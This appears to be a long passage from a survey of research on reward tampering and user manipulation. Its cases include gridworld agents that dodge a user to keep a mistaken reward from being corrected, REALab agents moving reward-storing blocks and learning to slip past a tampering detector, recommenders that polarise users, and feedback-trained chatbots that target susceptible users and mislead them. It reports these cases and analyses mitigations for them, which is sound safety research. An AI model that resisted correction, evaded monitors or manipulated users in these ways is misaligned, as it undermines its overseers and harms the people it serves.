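The tampering plan earns 12 because the agent scores each future step with the reward function that will be in place by then. Everitt and colleagues discuss an alternative that they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-rewriting programs. In this alternative, the agent predicts future states but scores all of them with its current reward function. If Sₜ is the state at step t and Θₜ the reward function stored at that step, an ordinary agent at step k maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over later steps, while this agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ).

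In the example, the current reward function counts diamonds. After spending 8 steps on tampering, the agent has 12 steps left, enough to collect at most 3 diamonds. It therefore chooses to collect diamonds from the start, because it scores tampering at 3 and collecting at 5.

This removes the arrow from the future weights to the reward, but the future weights still affect the agent's later actions. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to protect its reward function, even from people who want to correct it. Suppose the present function rewards rocks by mistake, and the agent has 20 steps and can deliver a rock every 4 steps. The user will correct the function after step 8 unless the agent spends 4 steps getting out of the way. An agent that foresees the effect of the correction expects to deliver 2 rocks if it allows the correction and 4 if it avoids the user, so it avoids the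 user. An agent that plans as though it will keep collecting rocks even after the correction expects 5 and 4, so it allows the correction.

Everitt and colleagues get the same result in their grid. The agent with foresight avoids the user and both switches, and gathers rocks. The agent without foresight has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets the corrected weights and gathers diamonds as intended. Orseau and Armstrong used the same idea to make agents ignore interruptions. Which agent is better depends on whether designers worry more about accidental changes to the reward function or about being unable to correct it.

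Both versions assume that nothing else in the environment reacts to the stored function. If other agents could read it, for instance, an agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Both also assume that the function scores states the same way whichever reward function is in place. For the agent with foresight, the stored function must also carry no information about the environment. Otherwise the agent might alter the function to learn something from the user's reaction.

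An agent that plans with its present reward function can still fake the function's input. In a second grid, the agent sees only four tiles at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's view of the goal area. The agent can cover its view with pictures of diamonds and then go to the goal area for the maximum reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the state instead of on what it sees. A model trained to predict future observations has to keep track of the real diamonds, because the pictures can come off. This approach works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly.

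### A reward stored in two blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) studies tampering in trained agents using a three-dimensional simulator that has no separate reward channel. A program stores each reward in the simulated room as the distance between two blocks along one axis, and the agent learns from that distance. The program sets the second block's position relative to where the first block originally stood. If the agent moves the second block, the program repositions it when storing the next reward, but if the agent carries the first block 30 units in the right direction, every later reading is 30 too high.

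In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each in a large room. It can also stand on a sensor to unlock a door to a large apple, which is worth 10 points and ends the episode. The best plan is to collect the small apples first.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained several agents on this task. They counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed from the true value by more than 10. An ordinary agent tampered in 78 percent of episodes and averaged 1.0 true points. It went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples. An agent that received its rewards directly averaged 14.8. It disturbed the blocks in 6 percent of episodes, presumably by accident, because the blocks had no effect on its training.

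To punish tampering, the researchers then trained a neural network to detect it. In a test on a separate ordinary agent, the network detected every episode with tampering. They then used it to train a new agent, subtracting reward when tampering seemed likely and ending the episode when the estimated probability passed 50 percent. The new agent learned to spin between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and in 46 percent of episodes it tampered without triggering the cut-off. A detector that works on existing agents may therefore fail once an agent trains against it.

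### Approval for single actions

Another approach is to make the agent discount future rewards more heavily. In the 20-step example, tampering takes 8 steps before it yields any reward, and collecting diamonds is the better plan if the discount factor is below about 0.81. At a discount factor of 0, the agent would never start tampering, but it would also have no reason to walk towards a diamond four steps away.

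Uesato and colleagues therefore replace rewards with approval. A supervisor scores each action by its long-term consequences, and the agent picks the action with the highest immediate score, so only the supervisor has to look ahead. A step towards a diamond gets a high score, while the first seven steps of tampering get low scores and don't yet change the reading.

The agent still has an incentive to take the last step of tampering. Suppose it is already next to a block, and the supervisor gives a reward of 1 for collecting an apple and 0 for moving the block. If moving the block adds 10 to the next reading, the agent receives 10 for moving it, compared with 1 for collecting the apple. In the experiments, short-sighted agents mostly gathered apples but tampered when their route brought them close to a block. Designers may also want the agent to take large actions, such as giving instructions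 to a separate controller, because people find these easier to judge. A single large action could then include the whole tampering sequence.

Decoupled approval removes the remaining advantage of moving the block. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, takes one, and asks for approval of the other. Training changes the probability of the action it asked about. If the agent moves the block half the time, the moves add an average of 5 to every reading, whichever action the agent asked about. Asking about collecting then returns an average of 6 and asking about moving the block returns 5, so the agent still learns to collect.

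The same argument works in general for policy gradients. If k is the action asked about, δ(s, k) its true approval in state s, and c the error that tampering adds to the reading, the average update is proportional to

average of [δ(s, k) × ∇log π(k | s)] + (average of c) × (average of ∇log π(k | s))

The error separates out like this because the agent chose the two actions independently. The last average is zero because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1, so raising some lowers others. The average update is therefore the same as if tampering were impossible.

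The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the reading whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because an action might raise only its own score, for instance by persuading the supervisor to approve of it. Suppose moving the block added 20, but only to readings about moving the block. If the agent moved it with probability p, asking about moving it would give an average of 20p, compared with 1 for collecting. Collecting would score higher as long as p stayed below 0.05. This fits the researchers' suspicion that decoupling may still help if the agent rarely takes such actions to begin with.

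The table gives their results for the main task. Each figure averages two training runs, measured over 5,000 episodes.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Rewards received directly | 6% | 14.8 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
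| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

Most of the fall in tampering comes from short-sightedness, and decoupling cuts the rest by about half or more. With policy gradients, decoupling reduces tampering to the rate of the agent that had nothing to gain from tampering, even though the supervisor never penalises it and the assumption in the proof does not strictly hold in REALab.

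The Q-learning version also needs a correction for how often the agent asks about each action. Without it, tampering rose from 12 to 19 percent, and the researchers describe a case where the uncorrected algorithm settles on a tampering policy. As with interruptions, the update rule can change what the agent learns from the same feedback.

These agents had an unusually good supervisor. The researchers simulated it with a network taken from the agent that received its rewards directly, so it had good estimates of which actions led to high returns. Human supervisors would have to make these estimates themselves, and decoupling makes that harder because they must imagine the results of actions that the agent didn't take.

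### Checking an experience before learning from it

The agents that Everitt and colleagues describe use their current reward function to choose plans, but most reinforcement learners learn from stored experiences instead of planning. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) adapts the idea to these learners. The agent checks whether learning from each new experience would change it for the worse, as judged by its current estimates.

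The agent first trains on experiences that contain no reward hacking. It uses these to learn a reward model, which predicts the reward of each action, and to estimate later returns. When a new reward differs noticeably from the prediction, the software makes two copies of the agent. It trains one copy with the new experience and the other without it, for 5,000 updates each in the standard gridworld settings. It then runs both policies from the same starting states and scores them with the original agent's reward model and return estimates. If the copy trained with the new experience scores lower, the software discards the experience.

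In the diamond example, a first experience of altered reward would lead one copy to tamper. The present reward model would score that copy at most 3 and the other copy 5, so the agent would never learn from the experience. If each score is within ε of the true return, the difference between two scores is off by at most 2ε. The method therefore always rejects an experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. Here the difference is 2, so rejection is guaranteed if ε is less than 1. An error of 0.05 per step in the reward model could add up to 1 over 20 steps, which would remove the guarantee.

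Both copies of the agent need many updates, because comparing the agent before and after a single update did not reliably prevent reward hacking. The policy changed only once the agent's return estimates were higher for the new behaviour than for the old, and by then the reward model also scored the new behaviour higher.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four gridworlds and three simulated control tasks, with ten runs of each. In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to 10. Ordinary learners exploited the false rewards, while agents trained with the method performed about as well in all seven environments as agents trained on the true reward. In the control tasks, training with the method took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

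The researchers also asked whether a penalty for departing from a trusted policy, as Laidlaw and colleagues proposed, could have done the same. For each gridworld run, they looked for a penalty strength that would rank the policy trained on the true reward above both the hacking policy and the trusted one. In rocks and diamonds, they found no such strength in any of the ten runs. The policy trained on the true reward differs so much from the trusted one there that a penalty large enough to rule out the switch also rules out the improvement.

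Much of the method's success may come from the clean data. Opryshko and colleagues tested agents without the comparison, training them on the predictions of a reward model frozen after the initial training. These agents matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven environments, including rocks and diamonds. The comparison mattered most in a gridworld where a supervisor, when present, punishes the agent for taking a shortcut. In that environment, nine of the ten runs without the comparison did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward.

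Clean data are also the method's main requirement. In one gridworld, 300 steps of training in a version without the false reward were enough, but without that training the method did no better than the ordinary learner. If the reward model has already learned to reward the wrong behaviour, the check will allow that behaviour. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, where a reward model trained on the game's score would favour circling. In another gridworld, the agent can tamper with its input through a bucket that makes every tile look like a watered tomato. The method worked there only when the researchers supplied a transition model that tracked the real tomatoes.

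### Whether training finds the way to tamper

An agent with an incentive to tamper may not discover how. The REALab agents could solve their task without learning that the blocks could move. When the blocks were too far from the apples, the agents didn't explore enough to learn about tampering, so Kumar and colleagues had to adjust the distance. In one of Opryshko and colleagues' control tasks, a robot arm must reach a target, but it also earns a bonus of 50 for staying in a small region for 15 steps in a row. The ordinary learner typically discovered the bonus only when the target happened to lie in that region.

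In the 20-step example, an agent acting at random becomes much less likely to discover tampering as the sequence gets longer. Suppose the agent has four actions, only one is right at each of the 8 steps of tampering, and a mistake means starting the sequence again. It will then complete the sequence in about one episode in 6,500. If tampering took 12 steps, it would still earn 8, more than the 5 from diamonds, but the agent would complete it in only about one episode in 2.4 million.

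These odds apply to random exploration. An agent that plans with an accurate model of the room could work out either sequence without trying it first. Kumar and colleagues argue that more capable agents will discover tampering more easily and recognise its value more readily, but they didn't measure this. The detector experiment offers some support, since the agent learned to get past the detector but took longer than the ordinary agent took to learn simple tampering. Distance and difficulty therefore protect the reward only against a limited amount of search, whereas decoupling aims to leave no form of tampering that would benefit the agent.

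### Predictions about tampering

Everitt and colleagues predicted that an optimal agent would flip the switches in their grid. Opryshko and colleagues later trained ordinary learners in a modified version that they had built to produce reward hacking, so the failure was to be expected.

In REALab, Uesato and colleagues expected the ordinary agent to tamper, and their theory predicted that decoupling would reduce tampering by short-sighted agents. The second prediction could easily have failed, because the agents used neural networks and the simulator broke the theory's main assumption, but it held for both Q-learning and policy gradients. The theory did not predict how often each agent would tamper, and the researchers report the alternating small movements that got past the detector only as an observation.

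The diagram, the reward and the simulator's rules were enough to predict that an agent could gain by moving the blocks, but not how close the blocks had to be before an agent would learn to move them. Kumar and colleagues found this out by training agents and adjusting the room.

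## Recommenders that change their users

The agents in REALab raised their reward by moving the blocks that stored it. A recommender is a program that picks posts, videos or articles for each visitor to a website. It can't alter the counter that records clicks, but its environment consists of users, and what it shows them affects their tastes. If some tastes lead to more clicks, or make clicks easier to predict, the recommender can get more reward by moving users towards those tastes.

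Recommenders have traditionally been designed to satisfy users' current desires. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend towards optimising long-term engagement instead, typically with reinforcement learning. An agent that plans over many recommendations can benefit if its early choices change the user in ways that increase later engagement.

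### When changing a user pays

Suppose a user gives neutral items an average of 0.5 clicks a round. Divisive items get only 0.3, but after two of them the user's tastes change, and divisive items then get 0.8. Over H rounds, where H is at least 2, the two policies earn

neutral = 0.5H

divisive = 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.8(H − 2)

The neutral policy is ahead by 1.5 to 1.4 after three rounds, but the divisive policy, which changes the user, is ahead by 2.2 to 2.0 after four and stays ahead. If the rounds never end, the divisive policy has the higher discounted total when the discount factor is above √0.4, or about 0.63. An agent with a discount factor of 0 considers only the next click and never shows a divisive item.

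Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They consider a user who has two possible sets of tastes and can't return from the second to the first. If the best average reward is higher after the change than without it (here, 0.8 against 0.5), every optimal policy changes the user's tastes once the horizon is long enough.

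The result depends on the change lasting. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who respond to recommendations by consuming less, which lets their opinions drift back to where they started. In the example, if the increase in clicks lasts two rounds before the old tastes return, repeating the cycle earns 0.55 a round and is still worthwhile. If the increase lasts only one round, repeating the cycle earns 0.47 a round and is no longer worthwhile.

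Shortening the horizon doesn't remove every incentive to influence users. Suppose a misleading headline gets 0.7 clicks but reduces the user's trust so much that each later round gets only 0.4. An agent with a one-round horizon shows the headline. An agent with a four-round horizon doesn't, because showing it would bring 1.9 clicks in total, compared with 2.0 otherwise. Carroll, Foote and colleagues also use clickbait as their counterexample, and they mention that avoiding it was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

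### Predicting user tampering from a diagram

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) starts with an influence diagram that contains only what the recommender records and does, and argues that it leaves out a cause. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. The recommender's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about federal politics.

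The diagram therefore needs another variable for the user's opinions. Recommendations can change opinions, and opinions affect later clicks, so the path is recommendation → opinions → clicks → reward. As with the stored weights in the previous section, this path makes an incentive possible. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if the agent can raise its expected reward this way. An agent "exploits" it if, in some state, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations did not affect opinions.

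The remedies for reward tampering don't carry over easily to recommenders. A click is worth 1 before and after the user changes, so an agent that plans with its present reward function still gains from the change. Designers could instead model the user's tastes and reward the agent for the clicks the model predicts. But someone who became interested in politics on their own would then keep getting recommendations based on their old tastes.

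To test the idea, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It gets a reward of 1 per click, and its inputs are how often it has recommended each source and how often the user has clicked. One of the five kinds of user, the "strong left" user, starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on left-wing items and a 0.1 chance of clicking on the others. Each recommended item from the opposing side multiplies the user's chance of clicking on their own side's items by a random factor that averages more than 1, but that chance can't rise above 0.75.

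The agent used tabular Q-learning. For roughly the first quarter of the episode, it showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing items, which revealed their views. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing items, which they seldom clicked on, and in the second half mostly left-wing items. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists, whom the polarisation rule doesn't affect, items that matched their initial tastes. It used the same strategies on kinds of user that weren't in its training.

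If the factor is always 1.1, seven right-wing items raise the strong left user's chance of clicking a left-wing item from 0.4 to the limit of 0.75. Showing those seven items first and then 23 left-wing items yields an average of 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75 = 17.95 clicks, compared with 12 for showing only left-wing items.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simple policy that recommends at random for ten rounds and then sticks to the source with the best record. It earned similar rewards, which they take as evidence that high engagement doesn't require tampering. However, about a third of its random items come from the opposing side, so it also polarises users, though not by design.

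### Selection among short-sighted learners

A discount factor of 0 removes the incentive to show divisive items, but the rest of the training procedure can restore it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that change the distribution of their own inputs. They call an incentive to do this "hidden" if the learner behaves as though the incentive didn't exist, and they built two small "unit tests" to find out which training methods keep it hidden.

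In the first test, a program predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best prediction is 0 for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first has no variance in the next round and becomes easy to predict. In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
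|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the present reward by 0.5 but lowers the next by 1. An agent with a discount factor of 0 should therefore defect, even though constant cooperation earns 0 a round and constant defection earns −0.5. It passes the test if it mostly defects.

Ordinary learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the resulting learners failed, especially in large populations with short intervals between replacements. None of the learners optimises for future reward, but those that have been cooperating get more reward than those that have been defecting, so the outer loop tends to copy the cooperators. The discount factor doesn't prevent this because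 it applies only to the inner learner's training.

Even without an outer loop, Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, from a starting point the researchers had chosen to make this possible. The agent seldom switched actions, so the rewards it saw for each action mostly came when it had taken the same action on the previous step. This made cooperation look about as good as defection.

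The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates then raises the next reward of whichever learner takes its place, so it gains no advantage when the outer loop compares them. In the unit tests, this reduced failures almost to the level of ordinary learners, but with ten learners and replacement after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

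Krueger and colleagues tested context swapping in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article made users more interested in that type, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. When the outer loop selected recommenders for how accurately they predicted clicks, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically dominated the service. Context swapping made no significant difference to these shifts. The researchers think it doesn't suit this environment because the copies of the environment diverge, so the best recommendations in one may be wrong in another.

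### Estimating and penalising the change

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues leave the incentive in place and penalise its effects. They train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network estimates each user's tastes at every step, using an assumed rule for how tastes lead to choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it pick items, use the network to simulate the user's choice, add that choice to the user's history and repeat.

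They then score the chosen items by three sets of tastes: the user's current tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. They use the last set to approximate how tastes would change naturally. The penalised recommender trains on the sum of the three scores. The scores shown here are averages over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Recommender | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By "natural" tastes |
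|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| The same, trained on the learned user model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 |

The long-horizon agent got the most engagement by shifting users' tastes towards items they would originally have disliked. The penalty largely prevented this. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but it looks small only when the penalised agent is compared with the short-sighted one. Compared with the unpenalised long-horizon agent, the loss is about 30 percent.

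The learned model was better at ranking recommenders than at measuring harm. It gave the unpenalised long-horizon agent a score of 1.28 by users' initial tastes and 2.05 by their natural tastes, when both true scores were negative.

### Simulated users and real ones

In all three simulations, the researchers gave the users the susceptibility that the agents exploited. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation rule themselves, although they based it on studies in which seeing opposing views made people more polarised. Krueger and colleagues note that shifts occur in their news service "by construction", and that they found only that selection increases them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues made users easier to predict at certain points, and acknowledge choosing a setup in which an agent would act on its incentive. These experiments are good evidence that learners find such weaknesses when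 they exist, but not that people have them.

More realistic simulators only partly solve this problem. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) simulates users with language models and bases their initial profiles on real histories, but the simulator's designers still chose to let the profiles change in response to recommendations. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a simulator on users' histories to predict how they engage, then freezes it before training a recommender on it. A recommender trained this way can learn to influence users only to the extent that the simulator predicts the influence will work.

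The best field evidence that a feed can change opinions comes from an experiment on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made users' opinions more conservative. For example, they became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, and neither switch changed party allegiance or hostility between the parties, according to *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026).

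Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found no such effect. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, describes two in which researchers showed users less content from like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts, and neither change made attitudes less polarised. The X experiment suggests one reason. The algorithmic feed led people to follow conservative activists, and according to the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, they kept following these accounts after the algorithm was switched off. Researchers may therefore learn little about an algorithm's earlier effects by switching it off.

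None of this shows that a recommender changed people's opinions because doing so earned more reward. The feed may have raised engagement by showing more appealing posts and shifted opinions as a side effect. To distinguish these explanations using Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, researchers would have to train the same system on people whose opinions it couldn't affect.

Click records are also ambiguous. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) considers a temporary boost to one category of content. Users may see more of that category afterwards even if their tastes have not changed, because the recommender learned from their responses that they already liked it. The published benefits of long-term optimisation are also modest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that live tests of reinforcement learning components at YouTube changed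 watch time by less than 1 percent.

### Language models trained on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language-model chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users of a therapy chatbot wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and some of them rated encouragement highly. Even when only 2 percent of users did so, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It recognised them by character traits in their background information, and still did so when that information no longer described them as gullible.

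This makes the behaviour hard to detect from average scores. When 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained model did no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety data barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75 percent of the training data. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from training. This stopped a booking assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

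The therapy chatbot exploits what its users already want and doesn't have to change them. In a setting closer to user tampering, users are unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who try it enjoy it and give higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks, so more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues trained over only one or two turns, and their attempts to train over up to ten were too unstable to increase the harm much. They also had no real users, but argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of people give ratings like these.

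### Which changes count as harmful

In the opening example, ten rounds of divisive items earn 7.0 clicks and ten neutral rounds earn 5.0. If we score every item by the user's original tastes, the divisive policy earns 3.0. The two measures therefore rank the policies in opposite orders, which is a value inversion. Designers can't say which measure is the intended reward until they decide whether to judge items by the user's earlier tastes or later ones.

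Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight ways to score an agent when the user's tastes can change, and find problems with all of them. Scoring each moment by the user's tastes at that moment rewards the agent for turning someone into a conspiracy theorist who then enjoys conspiracy theories. Scoring every moment by the user's initial tastes can lock in views that the person would have outgrown, and it doesn't rule out influence. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life, and an agent serving his initial wish pushes him to become one.

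Their strictest proposal accepts a policy only if every version of the user would like it at least as much as having no system. In the conspiracy example, the only policy that passes is doing nothing. They also point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that most people would welcome, so it can't be used alone to settle which changes are legitimate.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences away from a baseline. This allows gradual change, but someone still has to choose the baseline, and the paper accepts that the right one depends on culture and on a person's stage of development. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues use random recommendations as their baseline, but these also influence people. A limit on speed would also restrict quick changes of mind caused by a good argument, which Krueger and colleagues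 explicitly don't want to prevent. They prefer to remove the reward for changing people without adding one for keeping them the same.

Some researchers change users deliberately. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), consenting participants installed a browser extension that reordered their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds, and four of its five ranking methods were designed to reduce polarisation. A rule against all influence would forbid this too, so a change in opinions is not enough to justify objecting to user tampering. A better objection is that the agent changes people to get clicks, without their agreement and whether or not they benefit.

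### Predictions about changed users

Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram showed that user tampering was possible, but it did not show that the agent would first profile its users, then polarise them, then give them what they had come to like. The designers could have worked out the last two steps from the polarisation rule before training, as in the calculation above, but they report the strategy as an experimental result.

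Krueger and colleagues correctly predicted that larger populations and shorter intervals would produce more failures in the unit tests. They found by experiment that context swapping doesn't work in the news service. Williams and colleagues picked settings where they expected manipulation, but were surprised by how few rounds of training produced it and how poorly filtering worked.

Designers know the reward and the learning algorithm, so they can calculate that if showing a user two divisive items raises the click rate from 0.3 to 0.8, changing the user yields more total clicks from the fourth round on. But they lack a transition model for real users, because they don't know how people's tastes respond to what they see. The X experiment measured opinions after seven weeks but didn't show which items had changed them.

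## Pricing agents that learn to keep prices high

In simulations where two competing shops let learning agents set their prices, the agents often learn to keep prices high, although nobody told them to collude and they can't communicate. We might expect prices to fall to the competitive level instead, because each agent can gain customers by undercutting the other. A recommender also changes its environment, but it is the only reinforcement learner there, whereas each pricing agent is part of the other's environment and both keep changing.

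The agent's reward is the firm's profit, which is also what the firm's owner wants. Keeping prices high fails customers and competition law, which both rely on sellers undercutting each other. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) defines a multi-agent failure as a case where an agent harms its own outcome because of what other agents do. That definition covers a price war between the two shops but not high prices.

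### A market with two sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that sell similar products, each at a cost of 1 per unit. Both set their prices at the same moment in every period, and customers can also buy nothing. In the main version, the sales of firm 1 are

q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

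where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and its profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁. If each firm sets the best price it can given the other's, both charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 a period. If they maximise their joint profit, as a monopolist would, both charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337. A firm whose rival charges 1.92 does best for a single period by charging about 1.66, which earns it 0.412.

Each agent uses tabular Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.95. It chooses among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, and remembers both agents' prices from the previous period. Its table has an entry for each price in each of the 225 possible situations, 3,375 in all. The agents begin by choosing at random and do so less and less often. In the main experiment, the probability of a random price is 67 percent after 100,000 periods and about 2 percent after a million.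 Learning counts as complete when each agent's best price in every situation has stayed the same for 100,000 periods.

They measured the outcome as a profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The gain is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. It averaged 0.85 over 1,000 runs of the main experiment, and ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule. It fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

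High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the agents might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Economists call high prices collusive only when a scheme of reward and punishment sustains them. To test for such a scheme, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained agent to undercut for a single period, then let both agents follow their learned policies again. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and in most cases both agents returned to their old prices after five to seven periods. Where both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 whatever the size of the original cut. Undercutting was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases, and typically reduced the discounted profit of the agent forced to do it by 3 to 4 percent.

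After a small price cut, both agents set prices below the cut price. This makes sense as a punishment, but a system drifting back to its resting point would not do it. Agents without memory, which can't punish, earned only slightly more than the coarseness of the price grid would explain. With a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain was 0.16, of which the grid alone could account for 0.12.

### When undercutting doesn't pay

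A simpler game shows why punishment can hold prices up. Suppose each seller earns 3 a period if both keep their prices high and 1 if both undercut. If only one undercuts, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because undercutting earns more in the present period whatever the other seller does. Now suppose one seller keeps its price high until the other undercuts, and then undercuts for ever. With a discount factor of γ, the other seller can earn

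restraint = 3 / (1 − γ)

undercutting = 5 + γ / (1 − γ)

Multiplying both by 1 − γ shows that restraint is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, or γ ≥ 0.5. In general, γ must be at least the immediate gain from undercutting divided by the difference between the undercutting profit and the punishment profit, which here is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1). For the simulated market, the same formula gives (0.412 − 0.337) / (0.412 − 0.223), or about 0.4, the threshold that Calvano and colleagues report. Their agents' discount factor is 0.95, far above this threshold.

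Milder punishments deter undercutting only if sellers are more patient. If both sellers return to high prices after two periods of mutual undercutting, restraint pays only when the discount factor γ is at least 0.62. If they return after one period, restraint doesn't pay at any γ below 1.

The condition shows that high prices can last once both sellers have adopted suitable policies, but not that learners will adopt them. Undercutting forever is also stable, at every discount factor, because neither seller gains by raising its price alone. Many other stable combinations of prices and punishments lie between these two, and the condition doesn't determine which one occurs.

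Permanent punishment, the textbook example, never appeared in Calvano and colleagues' experiments. They attribute this to exploration. With permanent punishment, if each seller undercuts by accident once in 200 periods, high prices last about 100 periods on average, and then both sellers are stuck at low prices until they happen to raise them together. In 92 percent of runs, the trained agents instead returned to their usual prices from every one of the 225 possible pairs of prices.

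### Learning as a deterministic equation

We can try to predict what agents will learn by following their update rule. Chance makes this difficult, because each agent acts partly at random and its rewards depend on what the other does. Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2018), in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, removed this randomness by having agents keep their policies fixed over many interactions, then update on the average of what they experienced. As the number of interactions between updates grows without limit, the averages approach their expected values, so in the limit each pair of policies leads to exactly one next pair.

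For Q-learners without memory that repeat a single game, an agent's new probability of taking action a is proportional to

(old probability of a)^(1 − α) × e^(α × r(a) / T)

where α is the learning rate, r(a) is the average reward of a against the other agent's present policy, and a higher temperature T means more exploration. The discount factor has dropped out, because future rewards add the same amount to every action. In the dilemma above, if the other seller keeps its price high with probability p, restraint earns 3p and undercutting earns 5p + (1 − p), which is 1 + p more. With T = 1, two identical agents therefore stop changing when

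p = 1 / (1 + e^(1 + p))

The solution is about 0.23. Both agents undercut about three-quarters of the time, and with less exploration they would do so more often.

Learners do not settle like this in every game. Barfuss and colleagues applied their equations to two games with two states each. In one, based on penalty kicks, Q-learning and Sarsa usually settled on choosing sides at random, but they cycled when the learning rate was high and the discount factor low. The policies of actor-critic learners, the family that includes A2C, changed unpredictably, and tiny differences at the start grew over time. In the other game, the agents do best by taking turns to exploit each other. Agents that started with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 learned to do this when the discount factor was high enough, but agents that started at exactly 0.5 did not.

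Barfuss and colleagues left the comparison with simulated learners to later work. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) report in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* that the equations agree well with learners that update after batches of about 1,000 to 10,000 interactions, but not with those that use smaller batches. Ordinary Q-learning updates one entry at a time, whereas an agent using a very large batch takes every action within it and so updates all its entries together.

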